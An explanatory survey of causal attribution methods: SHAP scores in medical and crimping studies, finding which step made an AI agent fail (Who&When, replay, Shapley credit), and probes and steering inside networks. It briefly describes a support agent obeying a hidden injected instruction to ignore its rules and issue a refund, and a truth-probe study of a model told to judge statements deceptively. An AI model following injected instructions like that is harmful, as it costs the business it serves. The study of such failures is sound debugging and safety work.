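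*Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* says that medical authors often describe important features as causes of disease, perhaps without noticing, but it gives no figure. SHAP is common in medical research. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* found it in 63 of 76 studies, but that figure doesn't show how many of them made causal claims. There appears to be no similar count for engineering.

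Causal claims are hard to count because one paper can contain both a causal claim and a warning against it. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding in the brain, describes its scores under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis". The same passage says that SHAP does not infer causality and that the results are only hypotheses. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, gives a more specific warning that a high score for embryo quality is not evidence that improving the embryos would lead to more births.

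Some authors also misread what scores show about the predictor itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* found published claims that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. The motor's alarms scored 2.4 because they were 3 units above normal and each unit adds 0.8 to the prediction, so one more unit would raise it by only 0.8.

### Using scores to narrow a search

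Practitioners can defend using importance scores to narrow a search that an expert then completes. Wang and colleagues accept this use, arguing that researchers should use scores to form hypotheses and then test them by other methods.

*Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind for crimping, in which a press squeezes a metal terminal onto a wire. A sensor records the force throughout each stroke. The team recorded 1,617 strokes, about half of them with deliberate faults, either missing wire strands or insulation caught in the crimp. A predictor identified the right category in 95.9% of the strokes held back for testing. The operator's display then used SHAP scores to highlight the phase of the stroke that contributed most to the prediction.

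The compression phase had high scores for both faults. To test whether it mattered, Hofmann and colleagues removed each phase from the data in turn and retrained the predictor. Accuracy fell to 86.1% without compression but stayed at 94.8% or above when they removed any other phase. Compression also contains the most data points, which may explain part of the difference.

Two process experts partly agreed with the scores. For missing strands, both rated compression as the most informative phase, while the phase before it had a slightly higher average score. For caught insulation, compression scored higher, but one expert rated the two phases equally and the other preferred the earlier one.

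The expert still has to find the cause. Strands can be missing because a blade cut too deep or because the weight of the cable reel squashed the wire out of shape. The highlighted phase does not distinguish these causes, so someone has to inspect the blade and the wire. Hofmann and colleagues did not measure whether the display helped operators find the cause faster.

A short list saves time only if it contains the cause or leads to it. Simple correlation often produced such a list on PetShop, but at the water treatment plant Kernel SHAP did no better than guessing. The expert also needs to know when to distrust the list. Doctors could recognize that asthma looked protective because asthma patients received intensive care, but the job counselors made worse decisions when the scores conflicted with their beliefs.

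The harm a mistake does depends on how the expert uses the ranking. An engineer who used the milling machine ranking to decide what to inspect would check torque, speed and tool wear, which do cause failures under the published rules, and would lose only a little time checking process temperature. But an engineer who cooled the process because its temperature ranked first could cause new failures.

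## Which step made an AI agent fail?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, such as searching the web, running code or sending an email, and chooses each step after seeing the results of earlier ones. Some systems use several agents with different roles. When a run fails, the developer has a log of the steps, sometimes more than a hundred, and has to decide which one to fix.

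The step that looks worst in the log is often a consequence of an earlier one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund did the damage, but it only carried out the decision made in the step before.

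### What counts as the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run with step t corrected, the decisive step is

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

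This is the but-for test applied to every step, with the earliest step chosen if several pass.

Which step made the agent fail depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the first mistake in any log decisive, however minor, because the run would succeed if that mistake were corrected and no others followed. If the agent instead continues by itself from the corrected step, it may still fail after a minor early mistake is fixed.

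*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive error as the step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, approves it at step 5. The decisive error is at step 3 under the first definition but at step 5 under this one, because the checker could still have saved the run. Both steps pass the but-for test, but the two definitions lead to different repairs. If agents like the first will always invent facts occasionally, it may be better to fix the checker.

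When no single correction would fix a failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one example, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a computer program. One agent retrieved incomplete definitions at step 8, another passed them on unchecked at step 9, and a third made up a solution from them at step 12. The method chose step 12 because correcting either earlier step would have helped without fully solving the problem. However, a language model estimated these effects, and nobody reran the system to check them.

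### Reading the log

The simplest way to find the decisive step is to ask another language model, called a judge, to identify it from the log. The question can be explicitly counterfactual, as in *CoLFA* (2026), which tells the judge to assess how correcting an action would have affected the outcome. But the judge still only estimates what would have happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticizes researchers for defining causes by counterfactuals and then often attributing failures from the log alone.

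Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first widely used benchmark for identifying which agent and step caused a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling the agent and step responsible for each failure. Before they discussed their labels, each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of them. In 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step.

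That result was close to chance. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their logs average about nine steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average about 52 steps. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that picking a step at random is right 19% of the time on the short logs and 4% on the long ones.

Newer models have not solved the problem on their own. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave three recent models each whole log at once, and the models found the exact step in only 15% to 18% of cases. The paper's method, which first maps how the steps depend on one another, reached 52.7%. The table gives results for one of the models, GLM-5.2. The last column covers Who&When Pro, a later benchmark built by replaying successful runs up to some point and inserting one error, so the true step is known.

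| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within one step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole log once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

DeFA's large lead on Who&When nearly disappears if any answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. That is a weak standard for the short logs, where seven of about nine steps can count. But the simple judge often chose a neighbor of the right step, and a developer who reads the surrounding steps might still find the mistake.

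Scores may be higher on Who&When Pro because inserted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. Finding the step also does not explain what went wrong there. DeFA identified the type of error in only 41% of the Who&When Pro cases.

TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 220 natural failures from three systems. Its logs include what each agent saw before acting, whereas Who&When mostly records what each agent produced. The best log-reading method found the exact step in 30.3% of cases. When the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 17%. Someone who sees only an agent's outputs may not be able to tell whether it misread its information or never received it.

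Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may have no visible effect until a much later step fails.

The judge can therefore mistake a symptom for the cause, as someone might with the motor's alarms. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents most often wrongly blamed included those that retrieve or check information, where earlier errors first become visible. These agents were also among the most common true sources of failure, so a developer cannot rule them out. A judge model's internal signals may not help much, since *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they only weakly separate root-cause steps from the rest.

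A high score on a benchmark doesn't always reflect skill at diagnosis. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, have a decisive step that replay can verify. Where such steps are rare, the label usually marks the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step, regardless of what happened in the run, almost always matches that label.

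### Replaying the run with one step changed

Replay tests a suspected step by experiment. Software restores the run to the moment before the step, changes the step and lets the agent continue. Because language models choose their actions partly at random, a single rerun proves little. Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, therefore does the following for each step:

1. Keep every earlier step as it was.
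2. Have the same model choose this step again from the same information.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and record whether the outcome is bad.
4. Repeat many times, and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run.

Shah treats the run as a structural causal model. Redrawing a step gives a new value to the random part of the agent's decision at that step, without changing how the agent makes decisions.

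Suppose that the support agent, after reading the manipulated message, decides to give a refund 30% of the time and always carries out its decision. Many reruns would then give these results:

| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| Decide to refund | 30% | −70 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

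Redrawing a step also redraws every step after it. This is the only reason that looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision, which comes later. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect is still clear, meaning that its confidence interval excludes zero, which here is the decision to refund. Redrawing the steps after that decision no longer saves the run.

This rule can give the same answer as the rival definition of a decisive error. A checker that approved an invented fact might usually reject it on a second try. If so, redrawing the checker's step has a clear effect, and the rule selects the checker rather than the agent that invented the fact.

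Redrawing steps also tests only the agent's own choices, so it would never identify the manipulated message as the cause. Shah's software has other interventions for that, including replacing a tool's result or editing what the agent has read. If deleting the hidden instruction stopped the refunds, the developer would know that the agent's decision depended on that instruction.

### Two steps that fail only together

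The latest-step rule can miss one of two steps that jointly cause a failure. In one of Shah's tests, a run ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, and a third step has no effect. The published total effect of 0.91 implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn.

Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the chance of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers the chance to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total. The rule would choose only the second step, although both steps contributed equally.

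Shapley's rule divides the credit properly among the steps, which are now the players. Steps that have joined stay as they were in the failed run, and the others are redrawn. Keeping the first step raises the chance of a bad outcome from 0.09 to 0.30 if the second is redrawn, and from 0.30 to 1 if the second is kept. The first step's value is the mean of these two increases, 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455. The second step gets the same value, and the third gets 0. Shah's program, which estimates the values from random reruns, gave 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909.

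Shah tested the method only on small synthetic systems with planted causes, like this one. The tests show that the calculations work, but not how often the method would find the right step in a real agent's log.

### Did the repair work, or was it luck?

An agent that failed once may succeed on a second try without any repair. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) corrects for this with a placebo. The study tested 13 language models on 62 failures in a simulated online shop's back office. Each model read a failed run, chose one step and proposed a replacement action. The software made the replacement and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. It then did the same with the agent's original action, which served as the placebo, and subtracted the second success rate from the first.

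Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences among the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. As a placebo, Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, and the run still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, a useless diagnosis would often have looked successful.

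One failed run had 44 steps and included an incomplete email to a customer at step 43. Nine models proposed a better email at that step, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five reruns, compared with one of five for a placebo that repeated the original email. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which led to success in three of five reruns, compared with none for the placebo. A benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have marked one of these answers wrong. But a repair that works may come later than the original mistake, so the score measures how well a model can repair a failed run, not whether it found the earliest cause.

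Blaming the last step did not work well on this test. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 45.2 points when it could choose which step to change and 28.1 when it had to change the last one.

### The cost of replay

Redrawing each of 50 steps 20 times takes 1,000 partial runs, and Shapley values can take many more. A developer also needs a copy of the environment in which actions have no lasting effects, because they cannot take back a real refund or email. Shah's method does not cover tools with lasting effects.

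Repeating whole runs also takes a lot of computation. FAMAS reruns a failed task many times and looks for actions that are statistically associated with failure. CHIEF, the method introduced in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, builds a causal graph from the log without rerunning anything. The paper gives the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) that each method used per Who&When log.

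| Method | Tokens, long logs | Exact step, long logs | Tokens, short logs | Exact step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole log once | 21,581 | 5.2% | 5,833 | 13.5% |
| CHIEF | 55,085 | 29.3% | 19,504 | 52.0% |
| FAMAS | 431,620 | 41.4% | 116,660 | 23.8% |

FAMAS used about eight times as many tokens as CHIEF on the long logs, where it was more accurate, and six times as many on the short logs, where it was less accurate.

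AgenTracer used replay and inserted errors to create failures with known decisive steps, then trained a small model to find the step from the log alone, so diagnosing a new failure requires no replay. Without the task's correct answer, the model's published accuracy is 37.3% on the short logs and 20.7% on the long ones. Xia and colleagues got only 2% to 12% on the short logs when they tested AgenTracer with other underlying models. On the long logs, AgenTracer took 6,752 seconds and cost $3.20, including training, compared with 315 seconds and $0.15 for Xia and colleagues' own log-reading method. They also argue that replay can give unstable answers, because changing one step alters the later instructions and tool results.

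Adding reruns to log reading raised accuracy only slightly on TraceElephant, from 30.3% to 33.3%, or from 67 correct cases to 73. The method first proposed suspect steps from the log and then tested them by replay. The correct answers were human judgments, so a step could count as wrong even if correcting it would have saved the run.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a test that changes what the agent sees before one decision and compares only that decision. The test takes less compute because it doesn't run the rest of the task, but it cannot show whether a better decision would have prevented the failure.

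### Causal graphs built from logs

A causal graph can help a judge trace a failure back through the log without rerunning the agent. In methods such as CHIEF and DeFA, a language model reads the log and draws an arrow from each step to the later steps that used information from it. The judge can then follow the arrows back from the wrong answer.

In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The graph is 12 → 16 → 19. The table correctly had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the comparison left it out and used the film below it. Step 16 therefore turned correct information into a wrong result, and step 19 only repeated the error. The same reasoning identified the motor's blocked filter, because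 nothing earlier in the chain explained its abnormal value.

Tracing information works less well when agents get stuck, because they may repeat the same failed search many times without passing on anything false. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks for loops separately. Without access to the correct answers, its method found the exact step in 50.0% of the short Who&When logs and 32.8% of the long ones. Without the check for loops, these figures fell to 33.3% and 31.0%.

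When CHIEF used only its graph, accuracy on the long logs rose from 5.2% to 19.0% at identifying the exact step but fell from 50.0% to 37.9% at identifying the responsible agent. It reached 29.3% for the step and 77.6% for the agent only with further checks, such as whether a later step had already corrected an error.

The language model may also draw arrows for dependencies that do not exist, and these errors can carry over into the diagnosis. Even a correct arrow shows only that one step used another's output, not that changing the earlier step would have prevented the failure. Replay can test that, and it takes far fewer runs when there are only a few candidate steps. Liao and colleagues' method narrows each log to at most four candidates before a judge chooses among them. Redrawing each of four steps 20 times would take 80 partial runs, compared with 1,000 for all 50 steps.

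## If the failure is a model's own error, do importance scores name its cause?

Many models have no log of steps to replay. A network that checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia turns the image into an answer in one calculation, so a developer investigating a wrong answer usually starts with the inputs. Importance scores are better suited to this task than to diagnosing a machine, because a model's inputs do cause its output.

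Suppose the motor is running normally, but a technician's test button has forced the alarms to 3. The predictor, 0.2 × temperature + 0.8 × alarms, forecasts a loss of 2.4 units when the true loss is 0. The alarms score 2.4 and the other inputs score 0, so the scores identify the cause of the wrong prediction.

The scores can still miss an input that is wrong but looks normal, because they divide up the prediction's distance from the average prediction, not its distance from the truth. If the filter, temperature and lost output are all at 3 but someone has switched the alarms off, the prediction is only 0.6, which is 2.4 units too low. The missing alarms caused the whole error, but their score is 0 because 0 is their usual value.

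Finding the input is also only part of the diagnosis. *Feature salience* mentions medical networks that relied on chest tubes or X-ray markers instead of signs of disease. Suppose one hospital stamps a marker on its X-rays and also treats sicker patients. A network trained on these X-rays may learn to treat the marker as a sign of disease. A high score for the marker could show that the network used it, but not the reason, which is that the hospital is a confounder of the marker and the disease in the training data. Covering the marker may not solve the problem, because a retrained network could recognize the hospital by something else, such as the contrast of its X-rays.

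### One score, opposite behavior

Some scores cannot reliably answer even simple questions about the model itself, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for scores with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores for a case add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
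- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which moves the inputs gradually from baseline values to their actual values and adds up each input's effect on the output along the way.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one input, where a complete score has to equal the output minus the average output. Suppose the baseline values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the current value is 5. As the input goes from 4 to 6, one model's output rises from 4 to 6 and another's falls from 6 to 4. Both models give 5 at the current value, and both average 5 over this range, which contains a fifth of the baseline. If m is a model's average output over the rest of the baseline, its score is

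5 − (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × m) = 4 − 0.8m

If m is 0, both models score 4, and if m is 10, both score −4. The score depends on how the model behaves far from the current value, not on its slope near that value. The same construction works with many inputs if the model ignores all but one of them, because linearity then makes the score the same as with one input.

Any rule that uses only the score must treat the two models alike. If it answers "rising" with probability p, it is correct for the rising model with probability p and for the falling model with probability 1 − p. Its average accuracy across the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

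The theorem applies to models flexible enough to behave one way near the current case and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can. It does not apply to linear models, and the proof does not cover inputs with only two values, such as a marker that is present or absent. It is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how often trained networks behave like the two models in the example.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded what happened to the output, and checked whether the scores would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On some of the five data sets that were tables of measurements, the slope of the output at the input's current value was a much better guide. On the three image data sets, every method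 was close to guessing, but the researchers treated each pixel as a separate input, and a developer usually cares about a whole object, such as a marker.

The proposed alternative is to test the model directly by changing the input and recomputing the output. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, any effect must extend over a range of input values, so enough random trials will find it. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

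The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can change separately. Testing a whole marker takes far fewer. A developer can run the network on each X-ray once with the marker and once without it, and count how many diagnoses change. The edited images have to look realistic, though, or the editing itself may change the diagnosis.

### Watermarks and shortcuts

Developers also use importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture with the highest scores, to look for shortcuts that a network has learned. *Feature salience* tested this use with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats did, and in the last, none did. The researchers trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUROC, here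 the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks equally on both | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equally on both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned a shortcut, since they did much worse once the watermark no longer indicated a dog. Removing the watermark from the test pictures brought them back up only to 0.86, below the 0.90 of networks that had never seen a watermark. Training with watermarks equally common on cats and dogs worked better, because the shortcut no longer helped the networks tell them apart.

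The importance maps did not show which networks had learned to link the watermark to dogs. The researchers applied five scoring methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, to each test picture with and without the watermark. In all three groups of networks, the watermarked area had about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance. Whether the watermark had been linked to dogs in training or had been equally common on both animals explained only 2% to 3%.

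An edge-detecting filter that uses no network produced similar maps. The researchers also reversed the color coding so that darker pixels had higher numbers. The networks were as accurate as before, but for some methods, including the version of SHAP tested, adding the watermark now lowered the area's importance instead of raising it.

Some of this importance was justified. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermark did affect their outputs. But it would be wrong to conclude that training had taught these networks to associate it with dogs. The study used one type of network and the scoring methods' default settings, so the methods might do better with other networks or settings.

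### Tracing a wrong forecast to its source

A forecast can also go wrong because of a disturbance that began before the data reached the predictor. Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, treat the prediction error as a variable in a causal graph, alongside the inputs and the outcome. Their method, CD-RCA, learns the graph from past data and divides the error's outlier score among the noise terms, as Budhathoki and colleagues did for outliers in general.

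In a simulated test, X₁ and X₃ affect X₂, which affects the outcome. Yokoyama and colleagues made X₁ abnormal in 50 separate failures. CD-RCA identified X₁ as the cause, while five methods that use no causal graph almost never identified X₁ and mostly identified X₂ instead. They explain that X₂ alone is enough to predict the outcome, but predicting it without X₂ requires both X₁ and X₃. X₂ is a mediator, like the motor's temperature.

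CD-RCA assumes no hidden common causes. In a related test that traced an abnormal outcome instead of a prediction error, the researchers added one to three false arrows to the graph. The method found the cause in 65% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the disturbance, and the number of false arrows made almost no difference. They did not test missing arrows, which did more damage than false ones in Rahman and colleagues' tests.

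The researchers also examined the five worst forecasts of hourly water flow into the Taisetsu Dam in Japan. CD-RCA attributed the errors to soil water at two places upstream, which is plausible, but nobody knows the true cause. A simple ranking of the inputs by how abnormal they were had the same two at the top.

Even a correct result identifies only where the data became unusual. If sudden rain upstream led to a bad forecast, the developer still has to find out why the forecasting model handled it badly. The training records may have contained few storms, for example.

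### Signals inside a network

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activity. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from this activity, such as whether the network's answer will be wrong. The probe's weights define a direction, which is a combination of those numbers. A direction can predict an error without helping to produce it, just as the alarms predicted the motor's lost output. To test whether a direction helps produce the error, researchers change the activity and see whether the answer changes. They may remove the signal the probe uses, push the activity along the probe's direction (steering), or copy in activity from another run (patching).

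In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran a removal experiment on small two-layer networks that had to complete strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the last one still open. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true number. Removing the signal the probe used did not reduce accuracy. But blocking the link through which a closing bracket gets information from its matching opening bracket cut accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. Further tests indicated that the number of open brackets may help the network form that link, so the signal could still have a role at an earlier stage.

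In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict errors from a small language model's activity after it had attempted 100 math problems. On 200 other problems, the probe distinguished wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95. It might have done this just by detecting hard problems, so they also compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong solutions still had higher error scores, averaging 0.48 against 0.28 for the right ones.

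Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most only 3 percentage points in this model and 4 in a larger one, and the strongest steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. Patching in activity from a correct solution lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending that activity equally with the original lowered it to zero. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

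The patching result is weak evidence for this, because a patch that wrecks the calculation would lower accuracy whether or not the signal mattered. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. That gain could easily be chance rather than a causal effect, because the published rates fit 5 and 7 correct answers out of 15.

### Why an intervention can fail

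In *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), steering seven models at six strengths corrected none of their false answers to trivia questions. A model cannot be steered toward an answer it does not know, and the smallest models probably did not know many of the answers, since they had answered only about a tenth of the questions correctly. Roy and colleagues also point out that they changed the activity at only one layer and one position, and that a different intervention might work.

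The probe may also have found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens. If one describes the activity by directions that are uncorrelated with one another, a linear probe gives each direction the weight

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

Here c is the direction's covariance with the property, s² its variance, λ the regularization strength, and n the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without regularization, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates the probe. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

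Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. They took the model's activity for one person, replaced the part along the probe's direction with the same part from another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved toward the second person's.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the swap |
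|---|---|---|
| Probe without regularization | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with regularization | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the swaps themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The error in the last column would also be 13.7 without any swap, so the direction from the most accurate birth-year probe had no effect. Some of that probe's accuracy probably came from overfitting, because the researchers measured it on the training data. But they found the same pattern in a small network where the data included every possible sequence, which rules out sampling noise. So when steering along a probe's direction fails, the network may still be using the same information along another direction.

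Removing activity from a network can fail to reveal a cause if the network has a backup, just as the but-for test fails for the lightning and the match. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that patching the activity at one position outside the answer was enough to restore a model's ability to detect its errors. Deleting the activity there had no measurable effect. But at some layers, deleting activity at both that position and a second one did more damage than deleting it at the second alone.

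### Changing the answer without correcting it

Some signals do influence the answer, but changing them does not correct it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had told to judge statements deceptively. They split the model's activity into thousands of features and removed small sets of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. But in a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changes were from "true" to "false", and accuracy did not improve.

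*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect. On questions the models had answered wrongly, strong steering made them open with a refusal every time, but the share of correct answers never rose above 10%.

A probe can detect a real cause of errors without predicting when the model will get the answer wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted wrong intermediate results into arithmetic problems. Their probes recognized the altered problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models tested, but were close to chance at predicting whether a model would recover from the inserted error or give a wrong answer.

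A probe's high score may also come from a confounder in the test data. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 400 medical cases, of which 144 needed urgent attention. The model identified only 65 of the urgent cases, but a probe of its activity separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers describe this as a gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior. But a physician had written 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of the text would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

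Basu and colleagues also steered the model along the difference between its average activity on urgent cases it had recognized and on those it had missed. At the highest strength, the model recognized 19 of the 79 cases it had missed before, but missed 4 of the 65 it had recognized. At a tenth of that strength, it recognized only 5 of the missed cases, compared with 7 when steered in a random direction.
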